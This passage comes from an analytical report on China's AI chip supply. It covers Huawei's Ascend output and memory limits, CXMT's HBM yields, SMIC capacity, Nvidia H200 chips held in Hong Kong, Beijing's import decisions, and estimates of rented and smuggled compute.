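Epoch AI's total is about 1.2 million chips higher than Patel and colleagues forecast. The 750,000 chips with ordinary memory account for more than 60 percent of the difference. Another 280,000 come from a stockpile that lasted longer than they expected. The remaining chips depend on smuggling, which their forecast excluded.

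Patel and colleagues dismissed ordinary memory as unsuitable for leading language models. Ten days after they published, Huawei announced a roadmap that included the 950PR, and the chip was in mass production by early 2026.

### What the 950PR gives up

Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses memory similar to LPDDR, which is cheaper and slower than HBM and which CXMT already made in large quantities. The chip has 128 gigabytes of memory, the same as the 910C, but reads from it half as fast.

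| | 950PR | 910C | 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Times a second it can read 70 gigabytes of parameters | 23 | 46 | 57 |

As with the H20, the figure in the last row limits how fast each chip can write text for a single user, while processing a prompt depends more on how fast the chip calculates. Huawei therefore designed the 950PR to process prompts and the 950DT, which has the same processor but faster memory, to write the answers. A data centre can pass each request from the 950PR to the 950DT.

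This arrangement works well only if the data centre has enough of both kinds of chip. Extra 950PRs help with long documents and long histories of earlier steps, but they don't relieve a shortage of chips for writing. In 2026 Huawei can use 910Cs for writing too. Once the stockpiled memory is gone, it can't make more 910Cs, and the supply of new chips for writing will depend on Chinese and smuggled HBM.

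Patel and colleagues were right about the limits of ordinary memory, though they misjudged what Huawei would do. Their objection applies most strongly to reinforcement learning, which requires generating a lot of text. Counting chips in H100-equivalents obscures this weakness because it treats a 950PR and a 950DT as equal. A 950PR has more than three times the rated speed of the H20, which Nvidia used to sell in China, but only 40 percent of its bandwidth.

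It is unclear whether the 950PR's memory is HBM. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* lists the Atlas 350, a card built on the 950PR, as carrying 112 gigabytes of HBM, and Huawei says it designs its own HBM but doesn't say who makes it. Epoch AI doubts that the memory is HBM because its bandwidth is low, CXMT was producing little HBM at the time, and a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processors for HBM. It also allows that CXMT may have made a custom hybrid. The chip's bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes a second whichever type of memory it uses.

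### How much HBM CXMT can make

CXMT can build on its large production of ordinary memory. According to Tom's Hardware, it runs three factories that can each process about 100,000 silicon wafers a month, and its planned factories could take the total past 600,000. Its net profit for the first nine months of 2026 was $19.6 billion, so money is not limiting its HBM production.

The difficulty is in stacking the memory chips and connecting them vertically. In October 2026, Reuters reported that CXMT was about to begin limited production of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, even though only 20 to 30 percent of its output was usable. That share, called the yield, was around 70 percent at SK Hynix (*China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, Reuters, carried by The Standard). In tests, CXMT's product performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. That should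 still be enough for the 950DT, which Epoch AI says needs HBM3 or better.

Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers had raised their chip prices by 20 to 50 percent by September, as memory costs made it harder to increase output. This suggests that memory was scarce, although it was expensive worldwide that year. High prices for ordinary memory may also discourage HBM production. CXMT earned a gross margin of about 85 percent on its main business in the first half of 2026, and using a wafer for HBM at a 25 percent yield means giving up the ordinary memory it could have sold from that wafer.

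These reports suggest that Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 is optimistic. Tom's Hardware wrote in November that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. Epoch AI also assumes that XMC, a smaller supplier, will provide a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, but Tom's Hardware found no confirmed production on XMC's HBM line. If none of the 240,000 chips are made in 2026, Huawei's output would be 14 percent lower, at about 760,000 H100-equivalents.

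Epoch AI starts from SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT would devote 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It also assumes that five months pass between starting a wafer and finishing an Ascend chip. Together, these assumptions cut its estimate of 2026 chip output using Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. They also imply fast growth in 2027, because most of the wafers CXMT starts in late 2026 end up in chips finished the next year.

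If CXMT's capacity grows steadily between those dates, chips finished in 2027 will draw on about 32,000 wafers a month, compared with 9,000 for 2026. Epoch AI assumes Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75 to 70 percent as other designers compete for it. If yield doesn't change, Huawei's share would be enough for nearly 800,000 950DTs.

| Huawei's output | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 2026, Epoch AI's estimate | 880,000 |
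| 2027, if CXMT expands on schedule | about 780,000 |
| 2027, if CXMT is a year late | about 500,000 |

The 2027 rows assume another 750,000 950PRs, no smuggled memory and no newer chip. They suggest that running out of foreign memory would cut Huawei's output by between a tenth and almost half. Better yields or a successful new chip could fully offset the smaller drop. The larger drop would be hard to hide and would be good evidence that the HBM controls bite.

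Smuggling could ease the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). But sources told Reuters that HBM bought through unofficial channels can cost several times more. A Chinese chipmaker that pays those prices has to charge more for its chips or accept a lower profit.

### Whether SMIC can make enough processors

SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, is limited to older lithography machines and loses many dies to defects. A defect ruins the whole die, so larger dies are more likely to be lost. If defects are equally likely to land anywhere on the wafer, the share of good dies is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area in square millimetres.

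Epoch AI gives an example in which 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work. At the same defect density, 18 percent of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 35 percent of the 950's, which measure about 400 square millimetres. A standard 300-millimetre wafer also has room for about 140 of the 950's dies but only 80 of the 910C's, so SMIC would get around 50 working dies from each wafer of 950s, compared with 14 from each wafer of 910Cs.

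The smaller dies help explain why the 950 has a lower rated speed than the chip it replaces. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, McGuire read the decline as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling and that TSMC had made most or all of the earlier dies. Epoch AI's explanation is compatible with that reading. Huawei gave up some speed on each chip for a design that SMIC could make in quantity.

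SMIC probably has enough capacity to make the number of chips Epoch AI expects. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s need about 2.7 million dies, if one package in five fails. At 50 good dies a wafer, that takes about 4,500 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues conservatively put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, so the Ascends would use a tenth or less. SMIC could make the dies even if the yield were half as good.

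SMIC has little idle capacity, however. It used 97.3 percent of its capacity in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*. That figure includes many older kinds of chip, and SMIC doesn't publish a separate one for advanced production. To make many more Ascends, SMIC would have to add capacity or make fewer of its other products. Phone chips are an obvious candidate to cut, because Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi can still buy theirs from TSMC, as Patel and colleagues point out. Smartphones' share of SMIC's wafer revenue fell from 21.5 to 14.3 percent in a year, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). This is consistent with such a shift but doesn't show that AI chips replaced phone chips.

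Huawei is also building its own factories. Patel and colleagues say it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

### The stockpile of chipmaking machines

China's chip factories also depend on a stock of imported lithography machines, which use light to print a chip's patterns on silicon. The Dutch company ASML makes the best ones. China has never received ASML's most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. Its chipmakers instead bought more than $13 billion of deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

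In December 2026, Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reported an estimate that China had at least 340 DUV machines, more than double the number at the end of 2023. Only some of them make advanced chips. SMIC uses them to print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, which takes more machine time and creates more chances for error. Industry insiders put the resulting yield at about 40 percent, compared with the usual 80 percent. David Dai of the broker Bernstein says Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the machines they have.

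Chipmaking machines can process wafers for years, so a stockpile of them is more like installed GPUs than stored memory. A ban on new machines would stop Chinese factories from expanding with foreign equipment but would not immediately reduce their output. A ban on servicing could, because the machines need spare parts, software updates and maintenance.

In late 2026, Congress was considering the MATCH Act, which would press allied countries to match US restrictions on selling chipmaking machines to China and would end servicing of machines already there. IO+ says allies would have 150 days to comply, while Hindustan Times says eight months. Either period would let Chinese companies buy more machines and spare parts before the rules took effect, as they did with HBM. In early December, lawmakers were weeks away from deciding whether to add the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill.

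People who agree that China depends on foreign servicing disagree about whether to end that servicing. Chiu (2026) argues in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions* that continued servicing speeds up China's progress on its own immersion lithography machines, an advanced type of DUV machine, which are not yet ready for production. But a lithography specialist writing in Hindustan Times as Lithos Graphein warns that forcing ASML to leave could also help China learn. Its machines would probably pass to the Chinese company Shanghai Aishengna, which could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to study them. Neither estimates how long the machines would run without ASML, so it is not yet known when this stockpile would fail.

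China is also replacing foreign tools with its own. Bernstein estimates that domestic toolmakers won more than a quarter of the Chinese market in 2026, up from less than 10 percent five years earlier, according to Hindustan Times. Lithography is much harder to replace than many other tools. HBM may need fewer restricted machines. Patel and colleagues say CXMT can use older bonding equipment at a slower pace for little extra cost, buy machines for the vertical connections from Japan, and leave much of the stacking to Chinese packaging companies. If they are right, CXMT's low yields should improve with practice even under the current controls.

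### Other designers and the Chinese market

Huawei is the largest Chinese supplier of AI chips, but IDC's figures for the first half of 2026, reported by Baptista and Pan, include several others. The counts marked "about" are calculated from the shares.

| Supplier | Chips shipped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head, owned by Alibaba | about 140,000 | 7% |
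| Cambricon | about 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin, owned by Baidu | about 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | about 60,000 | 3% |

Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips than a year earlier, a drop of 44 percent. Other suppliers increased their shipments by more than that, so total shipments rose by roughly 5 percent. Chinese companies have replaced Nvidia's chips in number, but the market barely grew while AI companies elsewhere were rapidly adding computing power. IDC expects shipments to grow 19 percent over the full year.

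These figures are a poor measure of total computing power because they count slow and fast chips equally. IDC didn't say which Nvidia products it counted, or whether they included smuggled chips. Nvidia reported almost no direct sales of data-centre AI chips to China over the same months, so the 678,000 must consist mainly of other products, chips from intermediaries, or both.

The smaller suppliers increase China's total supply, but they compete with Huawei for Chinese HBM and SMIC's wafers. When memory is the limit, a new chip design from Alibaba or Baidu mostly changes who gets the memory. It adds computing power only if it does more with each gigabyte or uses a kind of memory that is easier to get.

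### Forecasts to 2030

Huawei says it plans to release a new Ascend generation every year until 2029, each with roughly twice the computing power of the last. In September 2026 it moved the launch of the 960DT from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 950DTs in a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, an order equal to two-thirds of the chips Epoch AI expected Huawei to make with Chinese HBM in 2026.

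Huawei also tries to make up for slower chips by connecting more of them. The Indian Express' *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* reports that it has shipped more than 1,000 systems of linked chips to over 370 customers, and that its newest design links 8,192 chips. Epoch AI cautions that distant chips in a system this large must share connections, so performance depends on the task and on Huawei's software. But it finds that Huawei's 950DT may match Nvidia's B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar, assuming prices of $20,000 and $40,000 respectively. The 950DT is therefore a reasonable alternative for a company that mainly serves models to users, provided the company can get the chips.

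McGuire's December 2025 forecast, which he used to argue against selling H200s to China, is the main pessimistic one. His middle case had Huawei making 400,000 chips in 2025 and one million in 2026, and his high case had it making 800,000 and two million. The middle case now looks too low, since IDC counted more than 300,000 Huawei chips in the first half of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 matches McGuire's high case, and its estimate for 2026 is halfway between his middle and high cases.

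McGuire's conclusion hardly depends on the number of chips, though. He expected Huawei to produce under 3 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 in his middle case and 4 percent in his high case, and he forecast 1 to 2 percent for 2027. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100s, so it puts Huawei's figure for that year at less than 4 percent, with 6 percent as the upper end of its range.

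Epoch AI projects that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028. That is roughly eight times the amount for 2026, but still only 1 percent of Nvidia's expected output. The reason for the gap changes over those two years:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
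| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

The third row is the product of the first two. As CXMT makes more HBM and the memory shortage eases, the age of SMIC's technology matters more. Nvidia's next chips fit about twice as many transistors into the same area as SMIC's best process can, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to last until 2030. Huawei hopes to catch up by stacking processors, a method it calls LogicFolding, and the first Ascend to use it is due in 2030. Many of the machines that bond the layers are outside US controls, so China can still buy them.

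Epoch AI's deliberately optimistic scenario for 2030 assumes that China's memory makers process 2 million wafers a month and devote 30 percent of them to HBM. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, at most a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. Epoch AI calls the estimate rough, partly because Huawei has not published specifications for the chip it would make. Even the low end is more than 13 times what Huawei was on course to make in 2026 with the last of its foreign memory.

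## The Nvidia H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong

In early November 2026, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources. Their combined rated speed is about two-thirds that of all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. The US government had licensed sales of the H200, and Chinese companies had ordered it in large numbers, but the Chinese government kept most of the chips out of the mainland. A shortage caused by China's own import restrictions is weak evidence that US controls bite, as with the H20 after August 2025.

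### What the United States allowed

President Donald Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The rule that followed in January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, the same as the H100. An exporter must meet several conditions before BIS will consider a licence case by case:

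- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The exports may not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips meant for American users.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, though it may test a sample of each batch.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list any remote users from China and six other countries.

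The testing requirement also lets the US government collect a 25 percent import duty on H200s bound for China. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing before they go on to China (Tom's Hardware, *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*). Exporters can't avoid the detour, because BIS still refuses shipments to China from other countries by default (Covington, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026).

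IAPS, a US think tank, estimates in its brief *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* that the cap allows about 890,000 chips. It estimated that American customers bought a little under two million H200s and comparable AMD MI325Xs in 2025, and took half of that. If American customers move to newer chips, the cap will hardly grow.

In November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had licensed 879,000 H200s and MI325Xs for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million sought, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The 3.4 million may count some chips twice, since Chinese companies can buy either from Nvidia or through distributors such as Lenovo. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Standard's *Nvidia H200 chips reach China in small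 shipments, FT reports* gives a US limit of 100,000 per company, which conflicts with the figure for Tencent. The committee's figures are probably more reliable because they come from licensing data.

### What Beijing allowed

By the time the US rule came out, Chinese technology companies had ordered more than two million H200s for delivery in 2026, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, according to Reuters reporting cited in *Nvidia's chips are back in China?* (Carroll, 2026). At about $27,000 each, the price given in ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, two million chips would cost $54 billion. ByteDance alone planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026, if Beijing allowed it.

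Beijing had already shown that it might not let Chinese companies buy the chips. In September 2025 its internet regulator ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and others to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market (The Decoder, *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*). The day after Trump's announcement, Geo News reported that H200 buyers would have to explain why Chinese suppliers could not meet their needs (*China limits access to Nvidia's H200 chips despite Trump's ban withdrawal*, 2025).

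China gave contradictory signals in January. The government asked some companies to pause their H200 orders, to prevent a buying rush while it settled the terms, according to Carroll. Customs officials then told agents that the chip could not enter the country, and makers of H200 parts paused production (NDTV's *China Blocks Nvidia H200 AI Chip Imports Despite US Export Clearance*). Yet Engadget's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* cites a Reuters report that China agreed that month to import several hundred thousand.

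Hardly any H200s arrived in the following six months. In July The Information reported that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Approvals could total fewer than 200,000 chips, and the government wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips for inference (via AsiaOne).

In August ByteDance and Tencent each received their first 10,000 H200s. Every purchase still needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, according to Goel's *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*. Regulators told companies they could use the rest of the chips in Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border. But *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Hong Kong can't supply enough electricity for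 them. At the H200's maximum rating of 700 watts, 600,000 chips would draw 420 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or cooling.

### Whether the July and November accounts agree

On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that "very few" licensed chips had shipped. South China Morning Post's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain trivial despite approvals* applies his statement to both Hong Kong and the mainland. Less than four months later, Reuters' sources said 600,000 chips were in Hong Kong.

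Both accounts can be true if the chips arrived in Hong Kong between the two. Chinese regulators were directing buyers there by August, when Nvidia had about 500,000 H200s in stock, built mainly for Chinese customers. Most of the chips in Hong Kong may have come from that stock.

Nvidia's revenue also looks too low for 600,000 H200s. Its licensed Hopper sales in the quarter to October were $2.4 billion, which at $27,000 each equals about 90,000 H200s, while 600,000 would have brought in $16 billion. Unless Nvidia sold them very cheaply, most of the chips in Hong Kong were still unsold or not yet in its accounts. Reuters' sources may also have counted chips that had only been set aside for shipment. Nvidia has not confirmed the 600,000 figure.

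| H200s (the first two rows include AMD's MI325X) | Number |
|---|---|
| Exporters asked to ship, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| BIS approved in the same period | 879,000 |
| In Hong Kong in November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Beijing was prepared to approve, as reported in July | fewer than 200,000 |
| Nvidia sold in the quarter to October, at $27,000 each | up to about 90,000 |
| Reached the mainland by November | about 10,000 at each of several large companies |

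The last row leaves out small numbers of chips that came in through intermediaries. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that one buyer in October was a Chinese university on a US export blacklist with close ties to the military.

Nvidia stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China in November and did not tell investors whether the halt was permanent (Financial Express). It set up a board committee on national security and export controls the same day it disclosed the halt (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, was not chief executive at the time but returned to the job on 23 November. Two days later, *China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) still described the shipments as stopped.

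### What the chips could do on the mainland

The H200 has the same rated calculating speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. It reads from that memory at 4.8 terabytes a second instead of 3.4. The Hong Kong chips therefore match about 600,000 H100s in calculating speed, 850,000 in memory bandwidth and just over a million in memory capacity. By calculating speed, they would add 22 percent to ChinaTalk's national total of 2.7 million H100-equivalents.

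For frontier training, how Beijing divides the chips matters as much as the total. At 40 percent utilisation, all 600,000 could finish a run of Grok 4's size in 24 days. Tencent's licensed 150,000 would need 97 days. If Beijing split 200,000 chips equally among ten companies, each company's 20,000 would need two years, and the 10,000 that several companies actually received would need four years. Shipments of that size help with experiments and medium-sized models, but they would support a frontier run only if the company combined them with a much larger number of chips it already had.

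IAPS estimates that sales up to the cap of 890,000 chips would raise China's total processing power by more than 250 percent over its projected 2026 baseline, and by more for inference, because of the chips' memory. This assumes that BIS licenses the full number, that Nvidia and AMD deliver them, and that Beijing lets them in. The percentage also depends heavily on the baseline. If 890,000 H200s are a 250 percent increase, the baseline is about 360,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of what Epoch AI expects from Huawei alone in 2026. The same chips would roughly double the year's new supply if it is measured by Epoch AI's figure for Huawei, and add a third if it is measured by ChinaTalk's national total.

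IAPS also estimates that with 280,000 H200s, DeepSeek would have matched Colossus 2, the large data centre of the US company xAI, as it stood in March 2026. That is more chips than Beijing was reportedly willing to let in for the whole country. With 100,000, IAPS estimates, DeepSeek could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month, or 8,000 per chip. If each chip generated 1,850 tokens a second, as an H800 does when running DeepSeek's models, each user would get about 20,000 tokens a day. This is plenty for a chatbot but much less generous for people who run AI agents all day.

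### The orders for three million RTX Pro 5500 cards

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could not get H200s in quantity, so they ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker chip that needs no US licence. It is a graphics card for professional computers and costs about $11,400, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, a Reuters report from October carried by The Indian Express. Chinese customers together ordered more than 6 million.

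Nvidia will fill few of these orders. One source told Reuters that buyers might get only 5 to 10 percent of what they had asked for, which would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards for the three companies. Another said Nvidia could make at most 3 million for the whole world in 2027. Deliveries start in the first quarter of that year, so the cards did not add to supply in 2026. Buyers who expect to receive a tenth of an order have a reason to order more than they need, so the 3 million cards the three companies asked for probably overstate demand.

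The companies want the RTX Pro 5500 mainly for inference. Each card has 84 gigabytes of memory, slightly more than an H100, and as many processing cores as Nvidia's best gaming card, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500*. But the memory is GDDR7, a graphics memory that is slower than HBM. A large model also has to be spread over many cards. The parameters of DeepSeek's V3 take up 671 gigabytes in 8-bit form, which would nearly fill eight RTX Pro 5500s, leaving no useful room for the KV cache. Five H200s could hold them with some space left over.

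The RTX Pro 5500 is poorly suited to frontier training because Nvidia did not design it to work in large linked groups. It performs similarly to the RTX 6000D, which big Chinese companies largely ignored in 2025 because they thought it was overpriced and hoped for something better. Their change of mind suggests that the better chips did not arrive. Beijing could still block the new cards, as it did the RTX Pro 6000D.

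### Why Beijing refuses chips its companies want

The companies probably don't simply prefer Chinese chips, since Alibaba and ByteDance sent edits to the conditions the US government planned to put on H200 licences. Khaleej Times reports this, citing a congressional summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer. The obstacle is the Chinese government, and there are several explanations for its policy.

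The best-supported explanation for China's refusals of H200s is that it wants to protect Chinese chipmakers. Regulators asked buyers to justify choosing Nvidia, considered tying H200 imports to purchases of Chinese chips, and wanted most H200s kept off the mainland. Their preference for allowing H200s for training also fits this explanation. Goel writes that Chinese developers increasingly use domestic chips for inference, while most still depend on Nvidia for training. A government that wanted to protect Huawei's market with the least harm to its AI developers would therefore allow imported chips only for training. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, also attributes the refusals to China preferring to build up its domestic industry (UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China*).

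Beijing may also fear depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off, and the H20's history and Nvidia's halt in November gave it good reason to. But a ban on future sales would not switch off an H200 already running in a Chinese data centre. The fear of a cut-off therefore better explains why Beijing wants an alternative to Nvidia than why it refuses chips already in Hong Kong. The two concerns are connected through software, because developers who keep writing programs for Nvidia's chips have less reason to make them work on Huawei's.

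In September 2025, Chinese regulators may have believed that they could do without Nvidia. They had concluded that Chinese processors performed about as well as the chips Nvidia was allowed to sell, and they expected domestic output to meet demand, as chipmakers hoped to triple it within a year (diena.lt's *Kinija imasi veiksmų prieš JAV technologijų gigantę*). But those Nvidia chips were weaker than the H200. By August 2026, Beijing was letting in some H200s so that leading developers could keep training competitive models. Overconfidence can therefore explain the early refusals better than the later ones.

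Some observers suspected that the customs block was a bargaining tactic. In January officials would not tell companies whether it was a formal ban or a temporary measure, according to NDTV, and such vagueness is useful in a negotiation. China had also asked for looser controls on HBM during the 2025 trade talks, so it may have wanted memory for Huawei more than finished chips from Nvidia. But no reported American concession preceded the easing in August, which makes this the weakest explanation.

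American officials had hoped that selling the H200 would slow China's efforts to replace Nvidia. Before BIS issued its rule, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said that China was rejecting the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). If Beijing also thought the sales would slow those efforts, refusing the chip was consistent with wanting a domestic chip industry, even if that set its AI companies back somewhat.

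### How much of the shortage US controls caused

For the first few months of 2026, the US and Chinese governments both blocked sales of the H200 to China. A US official told Congress on 24 February that Nvidia had sold no H200s there (Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)). The Commerce Department began issuing licences only in the spring, according to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, and by then Chinese customs was blocking the chip.

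From the spring until November, Beijing's limit held down the number of H200s reaching the mainland. Without it, companies could have imported up to 879,000 under licences that BIS had already approved, at least 680,000 more than Beijing was reportedly willing to admit. If BIS had dropped its own cap that summer, Beijing's limit would still have kept out nearly all of the 2.5 million requested chips that BIS had left unapproved. The shortfall in H200s during that period is therefore not evidence that US controls were directly biting.

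Washington bans Nvidia's newer chips outright, so Beijing has never had to decide whether to admit large numbers of Blackwells. Since it made an exception for H200s used in training, it would probably make one for a chip that trains faster. Leading Chinese laboratories had already found access to Blackwells abroad, according to a TechCrunch report summarised by UA.News. The US ban probably deprives Chinese developers of some training compute, but Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests that they lose less than the chips they would like to buy would provide.

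US controls may also have caused Beijing's refusals indirectly, as Brookings argues. The timing gives this some support, since the authorities turned against the H20 only after Washington had banned it and then allowed it again. But China had adopted plans to replace foreign chips years before the first US rule, and by 2025 Huawei was making enough Ascend chips to make a refusal practical. The controls and the rise of a domestic supplier probably both contributed, and there is no good way to tell how much of the loss each caused.

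Beijing can reverse its part of the shortage faster than Washington can reverse its own. It has had more reason to do so since the US began restricting rented computing in November, because Chinese companies now need more chips at home. If Beijing still keeps the H200s out while Chinese developers delay models for lack of compute, that will be strong evidence that it puts its chip industry ahead of the developers' immediate needs. Beijing's approval may no longer be enough, because Nvidia would also have to resume sales if it still owns most of the Hong Kong chips, as the revenue figures suggest.

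## Rented computing abroad, smuggled chips and the rule of November 2026

Besides the chips they could legally import, Chinese developers have used large numbers of Nvidia chips rented in data centres abroad and large numbers smuggled into China. Both sources include Blackwells, which Nvidia can't legally sell to Chinese buyers. Smuggling has always broken the controls, but renting appeared to be legal until BIS restricted it on 19 November 2026.

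### How much computing Chinese companies rent

*Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an estimate by Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, that roughly 30 percent of Chinese companies' AI computing power comes from data centres abroad. It also cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, made before the new rule, that this rented computing would grow from about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports the institute's projections as shares of China's total. Dividing the rented amount by its share gives the institute's implied totals.

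| | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad, H100-equivalents | 1.0 million | 2.8 million |
| Share of China's total | A quarter | A third |
| China's total | 4.0 million | 8.4 million |
| Part of the total inside China | 3.0 million | 5.6 million |

Thirty percent of ChinaTalk's national total of 2.7 million is about 800,000, so the sources give similar figures for rented computing in late 2026 even though their totals differ.

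The projection for 2027 is less plausible. Computing inside China would have to grow by 2.6 million H100-equivalents in a year, more than three times what Huawei would make even if CXMT expands its memory production on schedule. Other Chinese designers, imported H200s and smugglers would have to supply the rest. The shares are round numbers, so the totals are rough, but the institute probably expected more chips to reach China than now looks likely.

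Even so, the projection shows how much Chinese companies were counting on renting. They would have added 1.8 million H100-equivalents abroad in 2027, more than twice Huawei's likely output. Much of that would have been Blackwells, which suit frontier training better than anything Chinese companies can buy at home. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwells, according to Singh. If DePue is right, the companies had access to the chips but did not necessarily breach the controls, because they could have either rented them legally or used smuggled ones.

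### How many chips smugglers brought in

Only a small amount of smuggling is documented. C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, or about $30,000 each. It also identified 50 shipments worth $13.4 million to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, which at the same price would be about 440 more chips. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the total, because it counted only chips named in the records.

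C4ADS also looked at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, more than any other company in Southeast Asia. That would buy about 150,000 H100s at $30,000 each. C4ADS says Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China. But the imports alone are not evidence of smuggling, since Megaspeed runs data centres and could have kept the chips there and rented them out.

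Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) give the largest estimate. In *No Red Flags*, an article for SemiAnalysis, they say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. If the rest of the server, the network and the cooling together draw as much again, 1.5 gigawatts can run about 1.1 million H100s. A Blackwell B200 draws about 1,000 watts and has 2.3 times an H100's rated speed. With the same allowance for other equipment, 1.5 gigawatts would run 750,000 B200s, equal to 1.7 million H100s. Both results double if SemiAnalysis meant the power of the chips alone.

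| Source | What it covers | Amount | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4ADS | University purchases and identified shipments, 2023 to January 2026 | $15 million | about 500 |
| Epoch AI | All smuggled chips to the end of 2025 | | 660,000 |
| Nanos and colleagues | Suspicious trade visible in public statistics, 2026 | at least $11 billion | 220,000 to 500,000 |
| Nanos and colleagues | All restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China | over 1.5 gigawatts | 1.1 to 1.7 million |

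The conversion of the $11 billion assumes that each server holds eight chips and costs $400,000. The low figure is for H100s and the high one for B200s.

### Testing the trade statistics

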